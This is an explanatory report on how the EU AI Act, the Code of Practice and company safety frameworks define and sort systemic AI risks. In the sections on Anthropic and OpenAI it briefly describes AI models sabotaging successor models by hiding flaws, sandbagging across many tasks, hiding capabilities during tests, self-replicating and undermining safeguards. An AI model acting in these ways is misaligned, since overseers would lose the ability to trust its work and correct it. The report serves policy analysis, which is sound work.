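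The taxonomy is this broad partly because Uuk and colleagues adopted the text of Article 3(65) but took "systemic" to mean any large-scale threat to a society or an economy. They did not check whether each risk is specific to the most advanced models, a test that would probably have removed several categories. They also recorded what other authors wrote without judging how plausible it was, and based this first version on a rapid reading of the papers. The taxonomy is therefore weak evidence of what the Act covers, though it is a reasonable checklist of harms to consider.

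### How a model enters the class

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short briefing on the law, describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model can count as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" before anyone has identified a particular danger. Its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must then work out which systemic risks it poses.

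According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classified as posing a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training took more than 10^25 operations. It is also classified this way if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The Act uses compute as a proxy for capability because, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* explains, it was one of the relevant approximations available when the Act took effect. The total includes compute used for the main training run, the production of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. Companies plan this use in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total before the main run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before the model exists.

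A company that adapts someone else's model rarely has to meet these requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used for the original model. California's law has no comparable rule, although trade groups asked for clarity on modified models.

Under *Article 52* of the Act, a provider can dispute the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. It can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts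 change substantially.

In the Commission's view, a provider can't avoid classification by citing its safeguards. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon still poses the risk, and the refusals count only as a way of managing it. Hacker and colleagues read the Act differently, arguing that capability alone can't be sufficient because a highly capable model with near-perfect guardrails might not present any systemic risk. The Commission's approach seems safer, since users may find ways around a safeguard and thieves may remove it from a stolen copy. Recital 110 lists the potential to remove guardrails as affecting the risk.

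### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Several concern how the developer built the model and what it can do: its number of parameters, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance, autonomy and access to tools. The others concern how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

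That presumption settles only one criterion, so a model with 10,000 business users does not enter the class automatically. The presumption does allow the Commission to designate a popular model that is well behind the frontier. The provider's duties would then be less clear. Its model would belong to the class because of its reach, but a systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model might not have. Taken literally, the Act could require the provider to look for risks that, by definition, its model can't pose.

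After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must ensure that a list of models in the class is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### The threshold in 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and the amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not change Article 51. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. Its notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions neither a new threshold nor a designated model.

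The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the relevant part of the Code of Practice had asked for a change a year earlier, in a statement published with the final Code in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes the statement. The chairs had written the chapter assuming that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threshold had applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but the chairs feared that it would soon no longer single out the most advanced ones. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

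They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore measures other than compute. They also asked it to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Act already requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

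The compute threshold is fixed while the standard of capability moves, so the gap between them will keep growing. As training gets cheaper, more models will exceed 10^25 operations without coming near the frontier. Each of their providers will have to notify the Commission and either accept the duties or argue for an exception.

### Should the definition depend on the most advanced models?

The chairs worried that the class would become too large. Hacker and colleagues object that the definition is too narrow, because it implies that only the most advanced models can create systemic risk. They give the example of "nudification", in which people use image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. A weaker model that thousands of companies use could also spread a harmful flaw more widely than a frontier model with few users.

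They also object that the standard changes as better models appear. An older model may no longer count as among the most advanced, although it is as dangerous and as widely used as before. This problem seems more serious for new models than for old ones, because the Commission judges capability at the time of notification, and Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated. A model from 2025 might therefore stay in the class while a new model of equal ability gets an exception in 2027.

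Hacker and colleagues would drop both the link to the most advanced models and the requirement of an impact on the EU market. In their view, the remaining elements, together with harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, would narrow the definition enough. They point out that the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis as the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, yet its systemic risks need no market impact. That makes it hard to defend the market requirement as legally necessary.

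One reply is that other rules already apply to weaker models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build on it. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took at least 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Software that screens job candidates is high-risk whichever model it uses, and the largest online platforms must assess their own systemic risks. This reply works well for products in regulated areas but less well for an ordinary chatbot, which, as Hacker and colleagues note, often has no high-risk use and may not be part of a large platform. The chatbot's provider would have to write documentation, but not look for large-scale harms.

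Limited staff is also a practical reason to keep the class of systemic-risk models small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. The Code's chairs had supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100, though the two figures may not describe the same group. Adding hundreds of models would leave staff less time for the ones most likely to help someone make a weapon.

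Hacker and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that legislators may limit the heavier duties to certain models to spare small companies, provide a clear rule or concentrate enforcement. But they want the Act to state those limits separately, as a choice about whom to regulate, rather than build them into the definition of systemic risk. Their proposal could keep the number of regulated models the same, but it would add work for each provider and for the Commission. A frontier developer would have to assess harms such as hallucinations even if its model posed no more risk of them than a weaker model, and Commission officials would have to check the results.

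## How providers sort risks under the EU Code of Practice

A company whose model falls into the EU's systemic-risk class must identify which systemic risks the model poses. The AI Act's open-ended definition of systemic risk offers little practical help. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that definition into a procedure. Signing the chapter is voluntary, but signatories commit to following the procedure for every model they have in the class.

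A signatory builds its list of systemic risks by collecting candidate risks and keeping those that qualify as systemic. It also adds the four specified systemic risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) without assessing whether they qualify. The later steps in the chapter, from testing the model to deciding whether its risks are acceptable, apply only to the risks on this list.

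### Collecting the candidates

The candidate risks fall into five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These categories come from the Act and could cover almost any large harm, so the chapter adds examples that signatories "will draw upon" (text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). These include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, concentration of power, and illegal or false content.

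When listing possible systemic risks, a signatory must also take into account general research and data, which could include incident databases or interviews with vulnerable groups, and what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the Scientific Panel and from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Officials can therefore influence which risks signatories consider. If the AI Office published a warning about a particular harm, signatories would have to take it into account, although they could still decide that the harm was not a systemic risk.

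For each candidate risk, the signatory then considers where it might come from. The chapter lists a model's capabilities, such as deceiving people or controlling physical equipment, separately from its "propensities", or tendencies. A model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so, and a model with a discriminatory bias may do harm without any unusual ability. The chapter also lists circumstances outside the model's behaviour, such as how many people use the model and how easily they can remove its safeguards.

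### Essential and contributing characteristics

To decide which candidates are systemic, a signatory looks at two groups of characteristics. The three essential ones are the elements of the Act's definition: a link to high-impact capabilities, an impact on the EU market and spread along the value chain. The six contributing characteristics are mostly the drafters' own:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
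- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise rapidly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It is "compounding or cascading", meaning that it can trigger chain reactions or other systemic risks.
- It is "difficult or impossible to reverse".
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code puts cascades in the second group, although contagion is the core of systemic risk in finance. Under the Code, a risk can be systemic even if it sets off no chain reaction and all of its effects can be undone. Suppose that only the newest models can imitate a relative well enough to fool most people on the phone. Fraudsters use dozens of products built on one such model to take small sums from ten million Europeans, and the banks refund everyone. The harm does not cascade and the refunds reverse it, but the risk could still have all three essential characteristics.

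Conversely, a risk can have several contributing characteristics and still not qualify as systemic because it lacks an essential one. Fake nude images spread fast, are almost impossible to withdraw, and allow one person to harm many, and the chapter names non-consensual intimate images among its examples. But weaker models can make them too, so the risk may lack the first essential characteristic.

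The drafters had good reason not to make cascades or irreversibility essential, since the Act's definition mentions neither and a voluntary code can't add conditions to a statute. An earlier version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), listed speed, cascades, irreversibility and disproportionate impact beside the statutory elements without ranking them. It also listed practical considerations, such as whether international frameworks recognised a risk and whether a provider could assess it. The final text omits these considerations, which might have given providers an excuse to ignore harms that are hard to measure. It is also stricter because it includes the Act's requirements of an impact on the EU market and of spread along the value chain, which the second draft's list left out.

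How much the contributing characteristics matter is less clear. They "inform" the identification of risks, but the chapter sets no minimum number and gives them no weights. They probably matter most in borderline cases, such as judging whether an impact is significant, since a harm that is fast and permanent leaves little chance to correct a mistake. A provider would be misapplying the chapter if it rejected a risk only because the risk develops slowly, but it would have a much stronger case for rejecting the same risk because older models pose it too.

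### What changes when a risk is on the specified list

For every risk on its list, a provider has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. The main difference between specified risks and the rest is how the provider decides what level of risk is acceptable, which Measure 4.1 of the chapter covers.

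For a specified risk, the provider must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a provider might set one tier at finding known flaws in ordinary office software and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It could then test the model on a copy of such a network. The provider must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

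For any other identified risk, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are "not suitable". The table compares the two groups with candidate risks that the provider rejects.

| Step | Specified risk | Other identified risk | Rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting onto the list | Automatic | Provider judges that the risk is systemic | Provider judges that it is not |
| Scenarios, tests and estimates | Required | Required | Not required |
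| Deciding what is acceptable | Measurable capability tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk | Not required |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the next tier | Required | Required only with tiers | Not required |

The second draft required tiers for every identified risk, but it let providers define them by expected harm or by scenario as well as by capability. In the final version, tiers must refer to capability, so some exception was necessary. A capability tier for discrimination would make little sense, because the harm depends mostly on the model's biases and on who uses it for which decisions. But the exception allows criteria that are harder for outsiders to check. They can repeat a test of whether a model breaks into a network, while a criterion such as "complaints remain low" leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. The provider must still justify its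 criteria and include a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

### A worked example: companion chatbots and mental health

Suppose a provider releases a frontier model with a natural voice and a long memory. Forty companies use it to build companion chatbots, which 20 million Europeans talk to as friends or partners. The provider wonders whether the model could damage public mental health.

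The candidate risk belongs under public health, and the chapter lists "public mental health" as an example, so the provider would have difficulty claiming that the risk was unforeseen. Possible sources of the risk include the model's ability to persuade, a tendency to please users even against their interests, the number of users, and the vulnerability of lonely people.

Two of the essential characteristics are fairly easy to establish. All forty products inherit the model's way of talking to people, so its effects can spread along the value chain. Widespread depression would also affect the EU market through sick leave and health costs, even if the market requirement is read narrowly.

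The difficult question is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, since people can also become attached to chatbots that run on older models. Hacker and colleagues favour a reading under which the provider has to ask whether the newest models make the risk significantly higher. To find out, the provider could give some volunteers a companion based on the new model and others one based on an older model, and follow both groups for three months. Suppose the true rates of serious depression are 1.1 per cent with the new model and 1.0 per cent with the old one. Across 20 million users, that difference is 20,000 additional people. But under the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need roughly 160,000 volunteers in each group to detect it reliably. The provider is unlikely to run a trial of that size before release, and even if it did, people could disagree about whether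 a one-tenth increase is "significantly higher".

Only some of the contributing characteristics seem to apply. The risk grows with the model's reach and perhaps with its capabilities. Some of the harm is irreversible, because some people with severe depression die by suicide, and a single change to the model by one company could affect millions of users. But the harm would probably build up over months, and there is no obvious chain reaction. The chapter's recitals also cite the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully, and call for signatories to extrapolate from current rates of adoption. A cautious provider would therefore keep the risk on its list, but the wording doesn't clearly prevent a less cautious one from dropping it on the ground that older models also make adequate companions.

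If the provider keeps the risk, it has to write scenarios, such as one in which isolated teenagers talk to the chatbot every night and gradually stop seeing their friends. It then tests the model, perhaps with simulated users who become more dependent over hundreds of messages, and estimates how many people might fall ill. Capability tiers do not suit this risk well, because companionship does not become harmful at a particular level of skill. The provider could instead decide that the risk is acceptable only if the model encourages isolation in fewer than one in 100,000 test conversations and regular surveys find its users no worse off than users of the previous model. If the model did not meet both conditions, the provider would have to change it or limit its release, and assess the risk again.

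Much of the evidence would come from how people use a model after release. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways that analysing this use can help assess systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). For a harm that takes months to appear, such data may be more useful than any test before release.

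If the provider dropped the risk, the rest of the chapter would cover only part of the problem. Every signatory must consider harmful manipulation, so the provider would still have to ask whether someone could use companions to distort the beliefs of large numbers of people. But a companion can make a lonely person lonelier without anyone trying to manipulate them. California's law would not count the 20,000 cases as a catastrophic risk, although they are 400 times its casualty figure, because they do not come from a single incident and the model does none of the things the law lists.

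### How discrimination left the mandatory list

According to Latham & Watkins, the first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offences, CBRN risks, loss of control, automated use of models for AI research and development, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* notes that the draft also suggested there might be others, such as risks to public health.

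The second draft, a few weeks later, had five risk categories. The drafters moved automated AI research into a broader category, "loss of human oversight". They kept discrimination but narrowed it to large-scale illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies, which excluded deliberate misuse. The draft also required signatories to consider additional risks, including privacy violations and single points of failure, where many services depend on a few models.

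In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. The four risks that remained mandatory are the ones in the final Code. A week later, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that both discrimination and privacy were optional, although privacy had not been mandatory in the second draft either.

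The drafters' reason, which CDT quotes, was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to products. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model usually can't redesign the model, and its duty to manage risks covers only what it can reasonably fix through its own design or through technical information.
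- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers", contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, it was still uncertain how several duties apply to AI models.

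CDT also objected to the draft's legal reasoning, which it read as excluding any risk that doesn't result directly from a model's most advanced capabilities. It called this an extra condition on top of the threshold that a model has already crossed, and preferred to judge risks by the scale of their impact. That approach seems sensible as policy but weak as a reading of the Act, which defines systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

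CDT's empirical argument is stronger because it applies the drafters' own test. CDT cites research in which larger language models processed African-American English better than smaller ones but also showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern holds for current models, at least one form of discrimination gets worse as models improve. One line of research on one dialect is not enough to conclude that all discrimination does.

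In March, members of the European Parliament also protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objects to using a code of practice to "fully reinterpret and narrow down a legal text" that legislators had agreed on. It warns that the economy and democracy could suffer deeply if providers of the most influential models adopted extreme political positions, helped foreign powers interfere in elections or contributed to discrimination. The specified risk of manipulation would cover election interference but fits less well if a provider deliberately gives its model a political slant.

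Companies could influence the text through workshops for providers and general consultations, which drew 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It is hard to tell what companies asked for because the second draft's notes on changes refer only to "some respondents". Some of them found it onerous that a provider's report to the AI Office must match the document it used for its own decisions, and wanted to drop that rule. That sounds like a company's concern, but it is unrelated to the list of risks, and it would be speculation to say that industry pressure removed discrimination from that list.

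The final text came out in July, two months after the Act's deadline, and gave the critics part of what they wanted. Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk, and discrimination and privacy are among the examples that signatories must draw on. A provider can therefore no longer ignore discrimination, but may still reject it after examining it. The link to high-impact capabilities, CDT's main objection, became an essential characteristic of systemic risk. The final examples no longer mention single points of failure, although a provider could still consider them as a risk to critical sectors.

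### Who signed, and what they have identified

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Meta has the same duties under the Act for any model in the class, but must show another way that it complies.

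Probably well under 22 companies sort risks this way. Several signatories are small firms that may have no model in the systemic-risk class, and the European Commission treats signing this chapter as optional for providers that neither have nor plan one.

It is unclear whether any of these providers has identified a systemic risk beyond the four. In July 2026, OpenAI outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). But a company can comply with the Code without identifying a fifth risk, if it seriously considers every candidate and concludes that none qualifies. Providers also have little incentive to find one. An additional risk means more tests and another set of criteria that the model might fail, while a competitor that reads "specific to high-impact capabilities" more strictly avoids both.

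The AI Office is in a better position than the public to find out why a provider rejected a candidate risk. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those in the systemic-risk class about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. Those duties include assessing systemic risks, so the Office could ask a provider about a particular rejection. Signatories have to keep track of the key decisions in their assessments for this purpose, but they have to publish summaries of the assessments only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

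In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to documents is not enough. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without telling providers how to choose. The decision to reject a candidate risk would be an obvious one to include, because it determines whether the provider tests for the harm at all.

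### A proposal to test for danger as well as capability

Providers sort risks only after a model has been classified as posing systemic risk, and the Act classifies models mainly by their capabilities. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes checking for danger at the classification stage too. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

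Vanschoren argues that high capability and high risk differ. A model that does poorly on general benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) might still help someone carry out a cyberattack. He therefore recommends a "dual trigger", which would classify models by a combination of their general capabilities and their results on safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks measure harmful behaviour directly, for example by counting how often a model complies with dangerous requests. Related studies for the Joint Research Centre cover capabilities and a model's reach.

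Vanschoren proposes testing models in two stages because thorough safety tests are expensive. Every general-purpose model would first undergo cheap tests of general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a set threshold and showed no warning signs would normally need no further tests, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis. All other models would undergo detailed tests for specific dangers, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. A group of experts would set the threshold, and officials would update the tests about every six months.

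The two stages save money, but they weaken the case for the proposal. Because the CBRN tests come later, a model with modest general ability but dangerous knowledge of pathogens could pass the first stage unnoticed. A short CBRN test for every model would largely solve this. Like designation for reach, the proposal also faces a legal difficulty, because the provider of a model well behind the frontier might have few systemic risks to find beyond the four specified ones.

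The study also raises doubts about how well the specified risks can be measured. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests fairly mature but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, a model tries to persuade another model to send it money, which is weak evidence of how well it could persuade people. Researchers have many more tests for social bias, although Vanschoren warns that safety tests in general are often narrow. Signatories must still set measurable tiers for manipulation, but they can leave discrimination off their lists even though researchers have been measuring bias for years.

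## Sudden, irreversible and slowly accumulating harm

Under the EU Code of Practice, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if the harm would come quickly or be hard to reverse, but the Code requires neither. The US state laws don't mention speed or reversibility, although their single-incident rule makes them more likely to cover sudden harms. Some frontier developers give both properties more weight in their own safety frameworks.

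When a harm is both sudden and permanent, people have no time to respond and cannot undo it afterward, so the only protection is to prevent it. That is a good reason for a company to test for such harms before it releases a model and to rely more on monitoring for other harms. It is less clear what a company should do about harms that are slow but permanent.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the lowest figures that fit this definition, 2,000 people and $200 billion, are about 40 and 200 times the thresholds in the state laws. The hypothetical blackout, with 70 deaths and $2 billion in damage, would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI has other safety measures for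 smaller harms.

The company watches some capabilities more closely than others and calls them Tracked Categories. A capability belongs in this group if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of a model's capabilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level above.
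- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three kinds of capability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. A model first reached a Critical threshold in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, the Astra model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

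The last criterion contains an "or", so a slow harm can meet it if the harm is permanent. An engineered pandemic might take a year to kill most of its victims, but it may be unstoppable after the first week. Similarly, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities could be irremediable. The criterion excludes harms that are both slow and repairable. The 20,000 additional cases of serious depression from the companion chatbots in the previous section would probably fail it, even if OpenAI counted them as grave injuries, because depression develops over months and doctors can usually treat it.

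The criterion is harder to apply to gradual change because it isn't obvious when the outcome occurs. Suppose doctors rely on AI for diagnosis and slowly lose the ability to work without it. If the outcome is dated to the first year of declining skill, the criterion isn't met, because medical schools can still reverse the decline. It is met if the outcome is dated to the day when nobody is left who can teach the skill, since the harm is then very hard to remedy.

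OpenAI also has five Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. They are acting autonomously over long periods, hiding capabilities during tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. None of them covers gradual change in society. OpenAI removed persuasion, which comes closest, from the framework in this version.

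For legal purposes, OpenAI applies a much lower severity threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate compliance document published in May 2026, uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks (OpenAI, 2026). The definition includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and it does not require the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because that framework reflects the company's own priorities.

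### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no general numerical threshold for severity. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as the latest in December, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A footnote says that the term has its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and that Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses a far more extreme idea of catastrophe for itself than for regulators.

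One of the policy's four thresholds includes irreversibility. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and give wide access. A system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model that helps to train its successor might hide a flaw in the new model. The immediate harm would be a permanent increase in risk, without any deaths or property damage at the time, and the catastrophe might never happen. A law based on casualties would have trouble counting this harm.

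Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices. Reversibility therefore depends partly on the people monitoring the model. If an engineer finds the flaw within a week, the company can retrain the model, but if nobody finds it for five years, many later models may have inherited it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also has a separate entry for "diffuse sandbagging", a small-scale example of accumulative harm, which grows from many small events. In diffuse sandbagging, a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, so that no single task reveals it.

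Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" risks from "significant" ones. Its Critical Capability Levels describe the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The latest version, 3.1, appeared in April 2026 and is the fourth since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that less capable models may pose. So far these exist only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for the combined area of machine-learning research and misalignment (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend).

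Google DeepMind's framework has no criterion like OpenAI's for deciding which risks to cover, but how fast models improve affects when the company tests them. It sets alert thresholds below each critical level so that a fast-improving model doesn't pass the level before the next full assessment. Its concern about automated AI research is also relevant to slow harms. The company writes that the ability to automate this research may reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks", which could then lead to severe harm in several ways.

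### What companies commit to look for

Twelve companies had published such frameworks by late 2025, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

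The median score for identifying risks was 16 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. This is probably the most important finding for slow harms, because a company can test for a known danger on a fixed schedule but will discover a gradual one only if someone is assigned to look for risks that aren't on the list.

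All twelve companies also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues wanted a limit that combines probability and severity. Many frameworks instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies how many deaths would be severe, but not what probability of those deaths the company would accept.

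The low scores need some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. Their criteria also follow a 2025 paper by Campos and others, so a company that manages risk well in a different way could lose points. Campos is also an author of the study. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since issued new versions of their commitments. Google DeepMind's current version commits the company to keep assessing whether severe or significant risks may arise in other areas, but gives no method for doing so.

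### China's grades

Chinese officials have taken a third approach, which neither sets a casualty threshold nor starts from the most advanced models. A national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025 as guidance, not law. It sorts risks into three groups according to where they arise:

- Risks inherent in the technology, such as unreliable models and poor training data.
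- Risks from applying it, such as cyberattacks and false content.
- Risks that follow indirectly from its use, including changes in employment, emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots and disruption of the social order.

The proposed framework then grades risks on a five-step scale, from low to extremely severe. The grade depends on how capable the AI is and on where and how widely people use it. A model that a few people use for entertainment would get a low grade, but the same model might get a much higher one if hospitals across the country depended on it.

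Slow harms fit this scheme more easily because a risk doesn't have to be sudden, permanent or specific to frontier models. The companion chatbots would belong in the third group, and their 20 million users would raise the grade. But the grades are less precise than a count of deaths. Two officials could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether its risk was moderate or considerable. Guidance alone also doesn't require a developer to accept either grade.

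### Decisive and accumulative risk

In their frameworks, the three American companies mostly assume that the worst outcomes begin with a recognisable event, such as an attack or a model escaping control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In the familiar scenario, which she calls "decisive" risk, a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt and overwhelming catastrophe. She also describes "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms build up and interact until society can no longer recover from a shock.

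Her argument has roughly four steps. First, AI contributes to many moderate harms, including manipulation, insecure software, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Second, these harms make each other worse, as when people who no longer trust the news also ignore warnings about a cyberattack. Third, together they wear down a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb shocks. Finally, a shock that the society would once have survived sets off an irreversible collapse.

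Suppose the same attack on the grid happens twelve years later. By then, the utility has dismissed the engineers who knew how to restart the grid by hand, because AI does that work. Most people ignore real emergency alerts after years of fake ones, and the neighbouring region has no spare equipment to lend. The power is out for five weeks instead of five days, and 7,000 people die instead of 70. The additional 6,930 deaths result from changes that no one would have reported as an incident when they happened.

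The third and fourth steps are the most doubtful. Societies repair damage as it accumulates, and AI could speed up the repairs, for example by finding flaws in grid software before attackers do. Nobody knows where the point of collapse is, or whether a modern society has one. Past wars and epidemics killed millions without ending civilization. But the example does not depend on a collapse that severe. If gradual changes can turn a disaster with 70 deaths into one with 7,000, a risk assessment that covers only the attack will miss most of the danger.

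### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies without a final shock or any other disaster, even if every AI system works as intended.

They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. This is partly because of votes and laws, and partly because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. An employer who treats staff badly may face a strike, and a government that impoverishes its citizens loses revenue.

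If AI could do people's work better or more cheaply, companies and governments would no longer depend on people to do it. Each company would have a reason to replace its workers, because competitors that did so would have lower costs. Each government would have a reason to follow other governments. People would keep their formal rights but lose much of the leverage behind them. These changes would also reinforce each other. A state that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has more reason to listen to them, and they can then shape the laws and public debate that might have restrained them.

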